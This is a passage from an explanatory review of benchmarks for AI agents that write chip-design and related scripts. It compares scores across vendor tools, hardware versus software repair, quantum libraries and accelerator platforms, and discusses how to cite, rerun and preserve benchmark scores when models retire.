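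| Share of attempts | PyAether | SKILL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handed in nothing that could run | 3.7% | 10.4% | 6.8 |
| Script failed the official test | 13.8% | 30.4% | 16.6 |
| All failures | 17.5% | 40.9% | 23.4 |

About 70% of the deficit comes from scripts that the agent finished and submitted, so a longer time limit alone would leave most of it in place. Poor error messages may have contributed to these failures too, because an agent that can't find a fault may submit the script anyway.

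### Two vendors' place-and-route tools

Li and colleagues wrote parallel sets of script tasks for the two leading commercial tools for physical design, 88 for Synopsys IC Compiler II and 90 for Cadence Innovus. The sets cover the same nine stages of the flow, but their different sizes show that not every task has a counterpart. Seven of the eleven models scored as follows with one attempt:

| Model | IC Compiler II | Innovus |
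|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 34.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.8% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | 13.3% |

DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Opus 4.7 each solved 30 of the 88 tasks for IC Compiler II, but on Innovus, Claude solved 33 of 90 and DeepSeek solved 23. A buyer who saw only the IC Compiler II results would choose the cheaper model, which might score 11 percentage points lower on Innovus. The ten-task gap is uncertain, since the p-value could be anywhere from 0.002 to about 0.2 depending on which tasks each model solved.

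DeepSeek-Chat leads DeepSeek-Reasoner by 12 points on IC Compiler II but by only 2 on Innovus. With five attempts per task, the two models score almost the same on both tools, so the 12-point gap may reflect how reliably each model produces commands it knows more than which commands it knows.

The eleven models average 23.7% on IC Compiler II and 23.6% on Innovus, so the two sets are equally hard on average. Individual models' scores still differ by up to 8 points in either direction, so similar averages do not show that a particular model will score the same on both tools. GPT-5.5 leads on both, so changing vendor would not change which model is best here.

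Many of the failures involve made-up option names, which are errors specific to a vendor. Knowing when a tool should ignore routing blockages (areas closed to wires) is useful in any vendor's tool, but the name of the Innovus option for this, `-no_routing_blkg`, is useful only in Innovus. The models' mistakes suggest that they have often learned the general idea without the vendor's name for it.

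### Wrappers, versions and public documentation

A simplified wrapper like the one in EDAid's scripts can hide such differences. If a developer writes a wrapper with similar function names for another platform, the agent's work stays almost the same even though the underlying software is different. Similar scores on the two wrappers would be good evidence that the model understands the order of steps in the flow, but weak evidence that it could write native scripts for either platform.

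*FluxEDA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate layer for commercial tools. The agent calls commands from a registered list, and an adapter for each tool carries them out. The adapters spare the agent from dealing with each tool's command line, but they are not meant to remove the differences between tools. A timing analyser and a simulator, for instance, still differ in what their commands mean, how they keep track of the design and how they format their reports.

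FluxEDA also keeps a design loaded between calls. In one case study, an agent repairing signals that arrived too late tried a more aggressive change of gate sizes, found that the number of faulty paths rose from 130 to 133, and returned to the earlier saved state. On a platform where every call starts with an empty session, the agent would have to reload the design and repeat its earlier steps. A method that relies on quickly undoing changes could lose much of its benefit there, even if the platform offered the same commands.

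Written instructions may also fail to work on another platform. The agent in PDAGENT-BENCH uses "skill packs", folders of reference scripts and advice from senior engineers, each for one manufacturing technology and one tool, such as TSMC's 28-nanometre process with Innovus. The agent could carry a design through the whole flow with these packs, but when it had general manuals and guidebooks instead, it got no further than the first two stages on most designs. Li and colleagues point out that a team can add a pack for another tool without changing the agent's code. But someone has to write that pack, and the result with Innovus can't show how good it will be.

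A result may not hold on a new release of the same platform, because a model may reproduce commands that the platform's developers have since renamed or removed. Li and colleagues, who used 2022 releases, report minimal differences in commands between versions and say that their generated scripts are also compatible with the 2018 and 2020 versions. In the full-flow tests by Deng and colleagues, however, commands that depended on the tool's version or mode were a common cause of failure.

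The amount of public documentation probably explains much of the variation between platforms for a model without tools. In an extreme case from the early days of GPT-4, engineers at a chip company tested models on a Python tool that only the company had and on a commercial timing tool controlled through Tcl, allowing five attempts per task. GPT-4 solved none of the 146 easy tasks for the private tool and 20% of the 708 easy tasks for the commercial one. A model trained on the company's own material solved 49% and 45%, respectively. The two sets of tasks were not matched, but difficulty is unlikely to explain a score of zero on easy tasks.

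Including the manual in the harness should reduce this disadvantage. The PyAether results fit that explanation, since documentation search alone raised the score from 14.3% to 71.1%. In SKILL, where the model started with more knowledge, documentation search added only 19 points.

### From software repairs to hardware repairs

A much larger change is from ordinary software to hardware. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?*, tested agents built for software on the 511 hardware repairs in Phoenix-bench. An agent has to edit a Verilog project so that a failing simulation passes and the others still pass. The group compared the results with SWE-bench Verified, which sets the same kind of task in Python:

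| Agent program and model | SWE-bench Verified | Phoenix-bench |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 14.5% |
| OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.6% | 32.3% |

Both the scores and their order changed. Because the rows differ in both model and agent program, the table can't show which caused the reversal. Further results on Phoenix-bench suggest it was the agent program. OpenHands scored 33.9% with GPT-5.2, and mini-SWE-agent scored 12.5% with Qwen, so swapping the models hardly changed either program's score.

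Zou and colleagues conclude that software and hardware are fundamentally different engineering tasks, but their comparison of SWE-bench with Phoenix-bench, a hardware benchmark, doesn't prove this. They took the SWE-bench scores from a public leaderboard instead of running both benchmarks under the same conditions. The hardware repairs are also much larger. The developers' own solution typically changes 63 lines in three files on Phoenix-bench, compared with seven lines in one file on SWE-bench Verified.

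Size is probably not the whole explanation. Where the developers had changed the circuit description in only one place, Codex and Claude Code solved 53.9% of tasks and OpenHands with GPT-5.2 solved 47.7%. These scores are below the 60% to 73% that the group's four pairings reached on SWE-bench Verified, although some of the agents differ.

Zou and colleagues' explanation is that a hardware fault spreads along signals through many connected modules, while software agents stop at the file where the symptom appears. In 77% of the failures, the agent had edited no circuit files or had missed some of those in the developers' solution. But when the researchers gave Claude Code the list of files to change, its score rose by only 1.4 points. With the list, it solved 120 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 113 it had previously solved. Finding the right file therefore can't be the main obstacle.

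Showing the agents the simulator's log after a first attempt had a far larger effect. With one correction, Claude Code rose from 38.6% to 84.0% and OpenHands with GPT-5.2 from 33.9% to 75.9%. The agents can evidently write most of the repairs once they know what is wrong. However, the higher scores are not comparable with SWE-bench Verified scores, because the log comes from the test used for grading and can contain the expected values.

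### Quantum programs and accelerator code

Quantum-programming libraries differ much as rival chip-design tools do. Qiskit, Cirq and PennyLane are all Python libraries, but their commands and conventions differ. *QuanBench* (2025) covered only Qiskit. It warned that scores might differ in the other libraries but said the models' relative performance would probably remain stable.

Slim, Hamieh and colleagues (2026), in *QuanBench+*, put this to the test by adapting 42 of the tasks to all three libraries. A quantum program's output is a set of probabilities, so the evaluator can convert the result from any library into the same list and compare it with the correct one. The best scores were:

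| | Qiskit | Cirq | PennyLane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.5% | 54.8% | 42.9% |
| With up to five repairs | 83.3% | 76.2% | 66.7% |

Nearly every model did best in Qiskit and worst in PennyLane. Gemini 3 Pro led in Qiskit and Cirq, but GPT-5.1 led in PennyLane, so the QuanBench developers' expectation held only roughly. With 42 tasks, the difference in which model led may also be due to chance.

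Slim and colleagues found that repairs removed many errors in the use of a library's commands and left mostly errors of reasoning. But the repairs did not narrow the gap between the best scores in Qiskit and PennyLane, which was seven tasks in Qiskit's favour both before and after.

Part of Qiskit's lead may come from the choice of versions. To stay comparable with earlier results, Slim and colleagues used Qiskit 0.46, from early 2024, but 2025 releases of Cirq and PennyLane. Models have probably seen more code that works with the old Qiskit than with the newer versions of the other two. The tasks were also first written for Qiskit, which raises the same concern about translation as the PyAether tasks. Slim and colleagues removed two tasks that they could not grade consistently and changed three others, but they acknowledge that small mismatches between the versions may remain.

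An agent's score on writing code for AI chips can fall a long way from one platform to another, even when the programming language stays the same. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing kernels, small programs that carry out one mathematical operation on an accelerator such as a graphics processor. It used the same 110 tasks, all in a language called Triton, on six hardware platforms. AutoKernel, an agent built for this work, got 87% right on NVIDIA hardware and 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX.

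Because the tasks and the language were the same, the drop must come from the hardware, its compiler and other supporting software, or how the agent works with them. The grading does not explain the drop, since one of the three checks against cheating runs only on NVIDIA hardware, which makes the test stricter there. However, the numerical tolerances adapt to each platform, and most of the agents' results come from a single run. Neither is likely to account for 62 points, but both could matter for small differences.

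*MultiKernelBench* (2025) has 285 tasks for three kinds of accelerator and uses a separate language for each platform, as Zang and colleagues point out. The results of the seven models it tested also varied widely between platforms. A shared language is better for testing whether a method works on different hardware, while separate languages are closer to the work of an engineer who has to use each maker's own. There is a similar choice in chip design between a common wrapper and native commands.

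### A design that permits comparison

A fair test across chip-design platforms would start with matched tasks, half written with one platform in mind and half with the other. An expert should solve every task on both platforms to confirm that it is possible and to record how many commands it takes. Tasks that need one command on one platform and a long script on the other can stay in the benchmark, but readers should be able to separate them from the rest.

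One evaluator should then apply the same criteria to the results on every platform. For a layout task, it could test whether a wire of the required width connects two given points, regardless of which commands drew it. Comparing scripts with a reference would not work, because each platform has its own commands and the list of accepted answers may be more complete for one platform than for another.

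Several models should attempt every task on every platform, at least once without tools and once with the full harness. The PyAether and SKILL results would have been misleading if only one of these conditions had been tested. The harness should also pass on equally complete error messages wherever the software can produce them. If one platform's software can't, that is a real difference between the platforms and should count in the comparison. The published record should include the software release, wrapper, documentation and time limits for each platform.

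Changes between platforms take more tasks to detect than differences on one platform. Suppose two models each solve about 80% of tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between their results on a single task then has a variance of about 0.16. If that difference on one platform is unrelated to the difference on the other, the change in the lead between platforms has twice this variance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.16 / 0.10² ≈ 251.

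Detecting a ten-point change therefore takes about 250 matched tasks, compared with 126 tasks for a ten-point lead on a single platform. Two sets of 50 tasks, as in Wu and colleagues' comparison, are enough to detect only very large changes.

Papers should report results for each platform before any average. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads GLM-5.3-Flash by 2 points overall but trails by 4 in PyAether, the only figure that matters to a team that uses Aether. Zang and colleagues decline to combine all their platforms and kinds of task into one ranking, because an operation may have a finished implementation on one platform and none on another. An average would mix the agent's skill with the software's maturity. Even with a full table, results on two platforms are weak evidence about a third, and a company that uses the third would learn more from running a few dozen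 of the matched tasks on its own installation.

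## How should scores that cannot be reproduced be cited?

When outsiders can't run a system, anyone who compares it with a new one has to copy its published score or leave it out. Wu and colleagues did some of each in the main table of the EDAid paper:

| System | Model | ChatEDA-Bench | iEDA-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEDA | GPT-3.5 | 28% (copied) | 30% |
| ChatEDA | GPT-4 | 62% (copied) | 70% |
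| ChatEDA | AutoMage | 74% (copied) | blank |
| ChatEDA | AutoMage2 | 82% (copied) | blank |
| EDAid | ChipLlama-8B | 88% | 84% |
| EDAid | ChipLlama-70B | 100% | 100% |

The four copied scores come from *ChatEDA*. Each is the share of the 50 tasks on which human judges gave the model an A. The EDAid table marks each of these models with a symbol and names the source in a note, so readers can look the scores up. Leaving the AutoMage entries for iEDA-bench blank is also good practice, because the group had no results for them and any number would be a guess.

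Wu and colleagues attribute the blanks to the "unavailability of closed-source models", which is puzzling because AutoMage is the group's own model and all four EDAid authors also worked on ChatEDA. One of them lists a company called ChatEDA Tech as an affiliation, so the company may control the model, but the paper contains no explanation.

Lack of access to the models can't be why they copied the GPT scores, because they ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on iEDA-bench through OpenAI's interface and on ChatEDA-Bench with worked examples in the prompt. Repeating the 50 ChatEDA-Bench tasks without examples would have taken only 100 more requests, 50 for each model.

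A later table repeats the 28% and 62% without the symbol. They are probably the copied scores, since two new runs are unlikely to have matched the old results exactly. If so, GPT-4's 20-point gain from worked examples is the difference between an old score and a new one. On iEDA-bench, where both scores are apparently new, the gain is 14 points.

It is also unclear whether anyone judged the new scripts in the same way as the old ones, because the EDAid paper mentions neither judges nor grades. A different standard could matter for the smaller model, which leads AutoMage2 by only three tasks. AutoMage2 got an A on 41 tasks and a B on four more, where its plan was sound but its script was faulty. If those four had also passed, AutoMage2 would have scored 90%, ahead of the smaller model's 88%. That is an extreme case, and the larger model's 100% would still be ahead.

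### Why nobody can repeat the test

A score can be out of reach for several reasons, and they leave outsiders with different options:

| What outsiders lack | Example | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | AutoMage | Grade its old answers again, if they are public |
| An interface to the model | Claude 2, which Anthropic has retired | Grade its old answers again, if they are public |
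| A licence for the tools | EDA-Scripting-Bench | Work with a company that has one |
| The tasks | iEDA-bench | Ask the developers to run a system for them |
| The judge | The human judges in *ChatEDA* | Have new judges grade every system's answers |

AutoMage's weights have apparently never been public. The *ChatEDA* project page doesn't list them, and the whole repository is 42 kilobytes, far too small to hold a model with 70 billion parameters. *ChatEDAv1*, a public copy of the repository on GitHub, has no published releases.

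Another group could train a similar model, because Llama 2 is public and the journal article gives many of the training settings. But only some of the chip-design training examples are public, so the result would be a new model that needs its own name and score.

The project page also has no iEDA-bench tasks or ChipLlama weights, so outsiders can't use it to reproduce either EDAid's new scores or the copied ones. A paper should state separately whether it copied a score and whether others can reproduce it.

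Liu and colleagues at Changxin avoided copied scores by comparing their agent only with reduced versions of itself. They explain that no outside agent can reach the four commercial programs without their MCP connection, but they could presumably have connected one, since many agent programs support MCP. Their comparisons are good evidence of what each tool adds, but can't show whether another group's agent would do better.

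### Models that retire or change

A model behind a paid interface can disappear soon after a paper comes out, or even before. The next table gives actual or scheduled dates for some models that appear in chip-design and tool-calling benchmarks:

| Model | Role | Access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Under test in *ChatEDA* | 21 July 2025 |
| GPT-4 | Under test in *ChatEDA* and the EDAid paper | 23 October 2026 |
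| o3-mini | Judge in MCP-AgentBench | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Under test in PostEDA-Bench | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Default judge in LiveMCPBench | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under test and judge in PDAGENT-BENCH | Not before 17 February 2027 |

The October dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which records that the company announced them in April. By November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included GPT-4 or o3-mini, so both have presumably been shut down. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Once a provider retires a judge model, nobody can grade a new system by exactly the old standard, even if every model under test is still available.

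OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. *ChatEDA* took four and a half months from submission to acceptance, so a company could announce and complete a model's retirement while a paper is under review. If a reviewer then asks for another run of a baseline, the model it used may no longer be available.

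A model can also change while it remains available. "GPT-4" covers several versions, including `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`, and the plain name `gpt-4` points to one of them. If the company changes which one, the same program reaches a different model without an error message. Neither *ChatEDA* nor the EDAid paper names the version it used, so the 62% and the 70% in the GPT-4 row may come from different models. A dated name is safer, although outsiders can't check that everything behind it stays the same.

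The settings may also change. In October 2026, Anthropic released a version of its API that no longer accepts the randomness setting. Repeating an old test with randomness at zero requires an earlier version of the API and a model that still accepts the setting.

Parts of the harness can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation platform and its stored prompts feature to shut down on 30 November 2026. A group that kept its prompts or grading rules only there would lose them unless it copied them before then.

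A retired model may become available again. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available, and acknowledges that they limit research. The company has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models public again. Some cloud platforms set their own retirement dates, and OpenAI sometimes sells continued access to a retired model. "Not available from the maker in December 2026" is therefore more accurate than "unavailable".

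### How errors spread by copying

The explanation of a score can be lost when the score is copied from one table to another. GPT-4's 62% was originally the share of A grades given by human judges. EDAid's main table listed it as an "accuracy" and marked it with a symbol, which the later table omitted. Someone copying the score from the later table can't tell from it that the score came from an earlier paper with its own judges.

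Even an original paper can mislead a hurried reader. The method description in *ChatEDA* makes clear that people graded GPT-4, but one sentence in the results describes GPT-4 as "assigning" grades B and C. It is safer to take such details from the method description than from the commentary on the results.

Papers can misreport facts about a benchmark in the same way. For example, Liu and colleagues at Minnesota compare PostEDA-Bench with eight earlier benchmarks and agents in a table that lists iEDA-bench under OpenROAD instead of iEDA.

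ChipLlama-8B, when trained only on chip-design examples, scored 78% on ChatEDA-Bench and 50% on iEDA-bench. A reader who mistakenly believes that both benchmarks use OpenROAD would conclude that the iEDA-bench tasks are harder, and would miss the possibility that the model doesn't know the commands of iEDA, the platform that iEDA-bench uses.

It is unclear where the mistake began or whether anyone has copied it. Checking the original paper would have revealed it, since Wu and colleagues name the platform when they introduce the benchmark.

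Liu and colleagues also call ChatEDA open-source. The tasks and the wrapper are open-source but AutoMage apparently is not, so the label might mislead readers into thinking they can run the complete system. A comparison table could avoid this with separate columns for tasks, code and weights.

### Copy or run again?

There are good reasons to copy a score rather than run the system again. For example, one pass of the full Changxin agent through EDA-Scripting-Bench takes about 69 hours of working time and requires licences for four commercial programs.

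Copying the original developers' score also avoids the risk of an unfairly weak baseline. The developers know best how to run their system, and someone promoting a new system has little reason to spend weeks tuning a rival.

The ORFS-agent results in PostEDA-Bench show how a rerun can differ from the original. Liu and colleagues adapted the agent by removing its hand-defined settings and ranges, so the language model had to choose them. This makes the test more automatic, but a model that chooses badly will lower the score. The results are therefore a fair measure of the adapted agent but weak evidence about the original agent.

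These reasons hardly apply to the GPT scores in the EDAid table. The runs would have been cheap, and the group had designed the original test, so it was unlikely to run the baseline badly.

Copying an old score can also make a rival look weak, because the score reflects the harness used at the time. GPT-4 scored 82% on ChatEDA-Bench when given worked examples, but the main table lists only its 62% without them. AutoMage2 might have gained from examples too, but nobody outside the group can check.

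When a rerun is possible, it is best to publish both the copied score and the rerun score. If they differ a lot, readers know that something in the test conditions affects the result. The new system should have to beat the higher of the two. If a rerun is impossible, the old score is still useful as history, but a paper shouldn't use it to claim an improvement of a few points.

### What the citation should contain

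A full citation of GPT-4's score might read:

> In *ChatEDA* (2024), human judges gave GPT-4 (version not stated) an A on 31 of 50 OpenROAD tasks. The model had the wrapper's documentation and an instruction to think step by step, but no worked examples. Wu and colleagues copied this score in 2025.

This citation is much longer than "62%", but leaving out any part could mislead readers. Without the version, they may assume that the score belongs to whichever GPT-4 they used. Without the harness, they may blame the model for failures caused by a lack of examples. The judges matter because a program that only checks whether scripts run might have passed a different number of them. The date shows how old the result is, and the source lets readers check the rest.

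Some details of the harness seldom appear in comparison tables. For instance, AutoMage wrote its scripts with a beam search of width 4, extending the four most probable partial answers at each step, so its 74% is a score for the model with that search.

In a table, a copied score should be marked in its own cell. Wu and colleagues put the mark beside the model's name, but only one of the two scores in the GPT rows is copied, so readers need the note to tell which.

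A missing score should be left blank rather than estimated from another benchmark. For example, AutoMage2 scored 82% on ChatEDA-Bench, but its score on iEDA-bench is missing. GPT-4 scored 8 points higher on iEDA-bench than on ChatEDA-Bench, which would suggest 90% for AutoMage2. The ChipLlama-8B version trained only on chip design scored 28 points lower, which would suggest 54%. Neither model is similar enough to AutoMage2 to show which estimate is more accurate.

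Writers can also fill gaps by accident in the text rather than the table. Wu and colleagues write that earlier specialist models such as AutoMage2 "only show reliable performance on a single platform". This is true in the sense that the group tested AutoMage2 on only one platform, but readers could easily take it as a finding that the model fails on others, for which the paper has no evidence.

### Running one shared model again

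An anchor is a model from the old comparison that the new paper runs again under its own conditions. If the anchor's score changes, the other old scores might have changed too. A simple correction adds the anchor's change to the copied score:

corrected score = copied score + (anchor's new score − anchor's old score).

Suppose Wu and colleagues had run GPT-4 on ChatEDA-Bench again, without worked examples, and got 72% instead of 62%. The 72% is invented, and the other scores are real:

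| | Old conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, the anchor | 62% | 72% |
| AutoMage2 | 82% | not available |
| EDAid with ChipLlama-8B | not tested | 88% |

The corrected score for AutoMage2 is 82 + (72 − 62) = 92%. EDAid's smaller model had appeared to be 6 points ahead of AutoMage2 but is 4 points behind after the correction.

The correction assumes that the new conditions help every model by the same amount, which may well be wrong. Perhaps the new judges are more lenient and pass some scripts that the old ones would have failed. If so, GPT-4 had more to gain, because it had failed 19 tasks and AutoMage2 only nine. GPT-4 gained five tasks, or 26% of its failures. The same share of AutoMage2's failures would raise its score to about 87%, a point behind EDAid's smaller model. One anchor can't show which assumption is right, but several with different scores would help by showing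 whether weaker models gain more.

If GPT-4's score rose because OpenAI had replaced the model with a newer version, correcting AutoMage2's score would not be justified, since AutoMage2's weights have not changed. An anchor with public weights avoids this problem.

A new run can also differ from the published score by chance. Earlier results suggest that a score on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points between runs. The difference between two runs of the same model then has a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, so even a 10-point change could be chance. Repeating the new run would help, but the uncertainty in the old score would still depend on how many runs the original group made.

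An anchor also doesn't show how a better harness would affect AutoMage2's score. GPT-4 gained far more from worked examples than ChipLlama-70B did, so GPT-4's gain would be a poor predictor of a specialist model's.

The five models in *ChatEDA* were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, AutoMage and AutoMage2. Outsiders can apparently no longer get any of them from their makers, so none can now be used as an anchor. Developers of a new benchmark can avoid this problem by including at least one model with public weights, such as an unmodified Llama, and publishing its exact version and settings. Anyone can keep a copy of such a model and use it after the commercial models are withdrawn.

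### Saving the answers

Saved answers can solve some problems that an anchor can't. AutoMage2's scripts for the 50 tasks would fit in a single text file. If that file were public, new judges could mix those scripts with EDAid's and grade them all without knowing which system wrote each one. Nobody would need AutoMage2's weights, and a change of judges could no longer explain the difference in scores. The harnesses would still differ, because AutoMage2 wrote its scripts without worked examples.

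The same file would have allowed a separate check on the judges. If the new judges had graded GPT-4's old scripts and given 31 of them an A, any change in a fresh run would have come from the model, the harness or chance.

For an agent that calls tools one at a time, the record should also include the tool output and the finished design. *EDA Bench* could regrade its circuit boards because its developers had kept the project files, and Gurram could rescore old runs from their surviving records.

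Model outputs and logs are hard to recover later. Someone on OpenAI's developer forum asked for archived outputs and logs from an old version of GPT-3.5. A model's answers are worth saving even if nobody has a use for them yet, because no one can produce more once the model is no longer available.

*ChatEDA* prints scripts by AutoMage2 and GPT-4 for a handful of example tasks. In one of them, a grid search for the best balance of area, power and performance, AutoMage2 "performed excellently" according to the paper. Its script requests all three measurements from the wrapper at once and then tests whether the result is smaller than a single number. If the wrapper returns three separate values, Python can't make that comparison, and the script will stop after its first run through the design flow. But the wrapper may combine the values, and the paper doesn't give this script's grade, so the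 script may be correct. Anyone with the wrapper can run the script to find out, which is impossible for the answers that the group did not publish.
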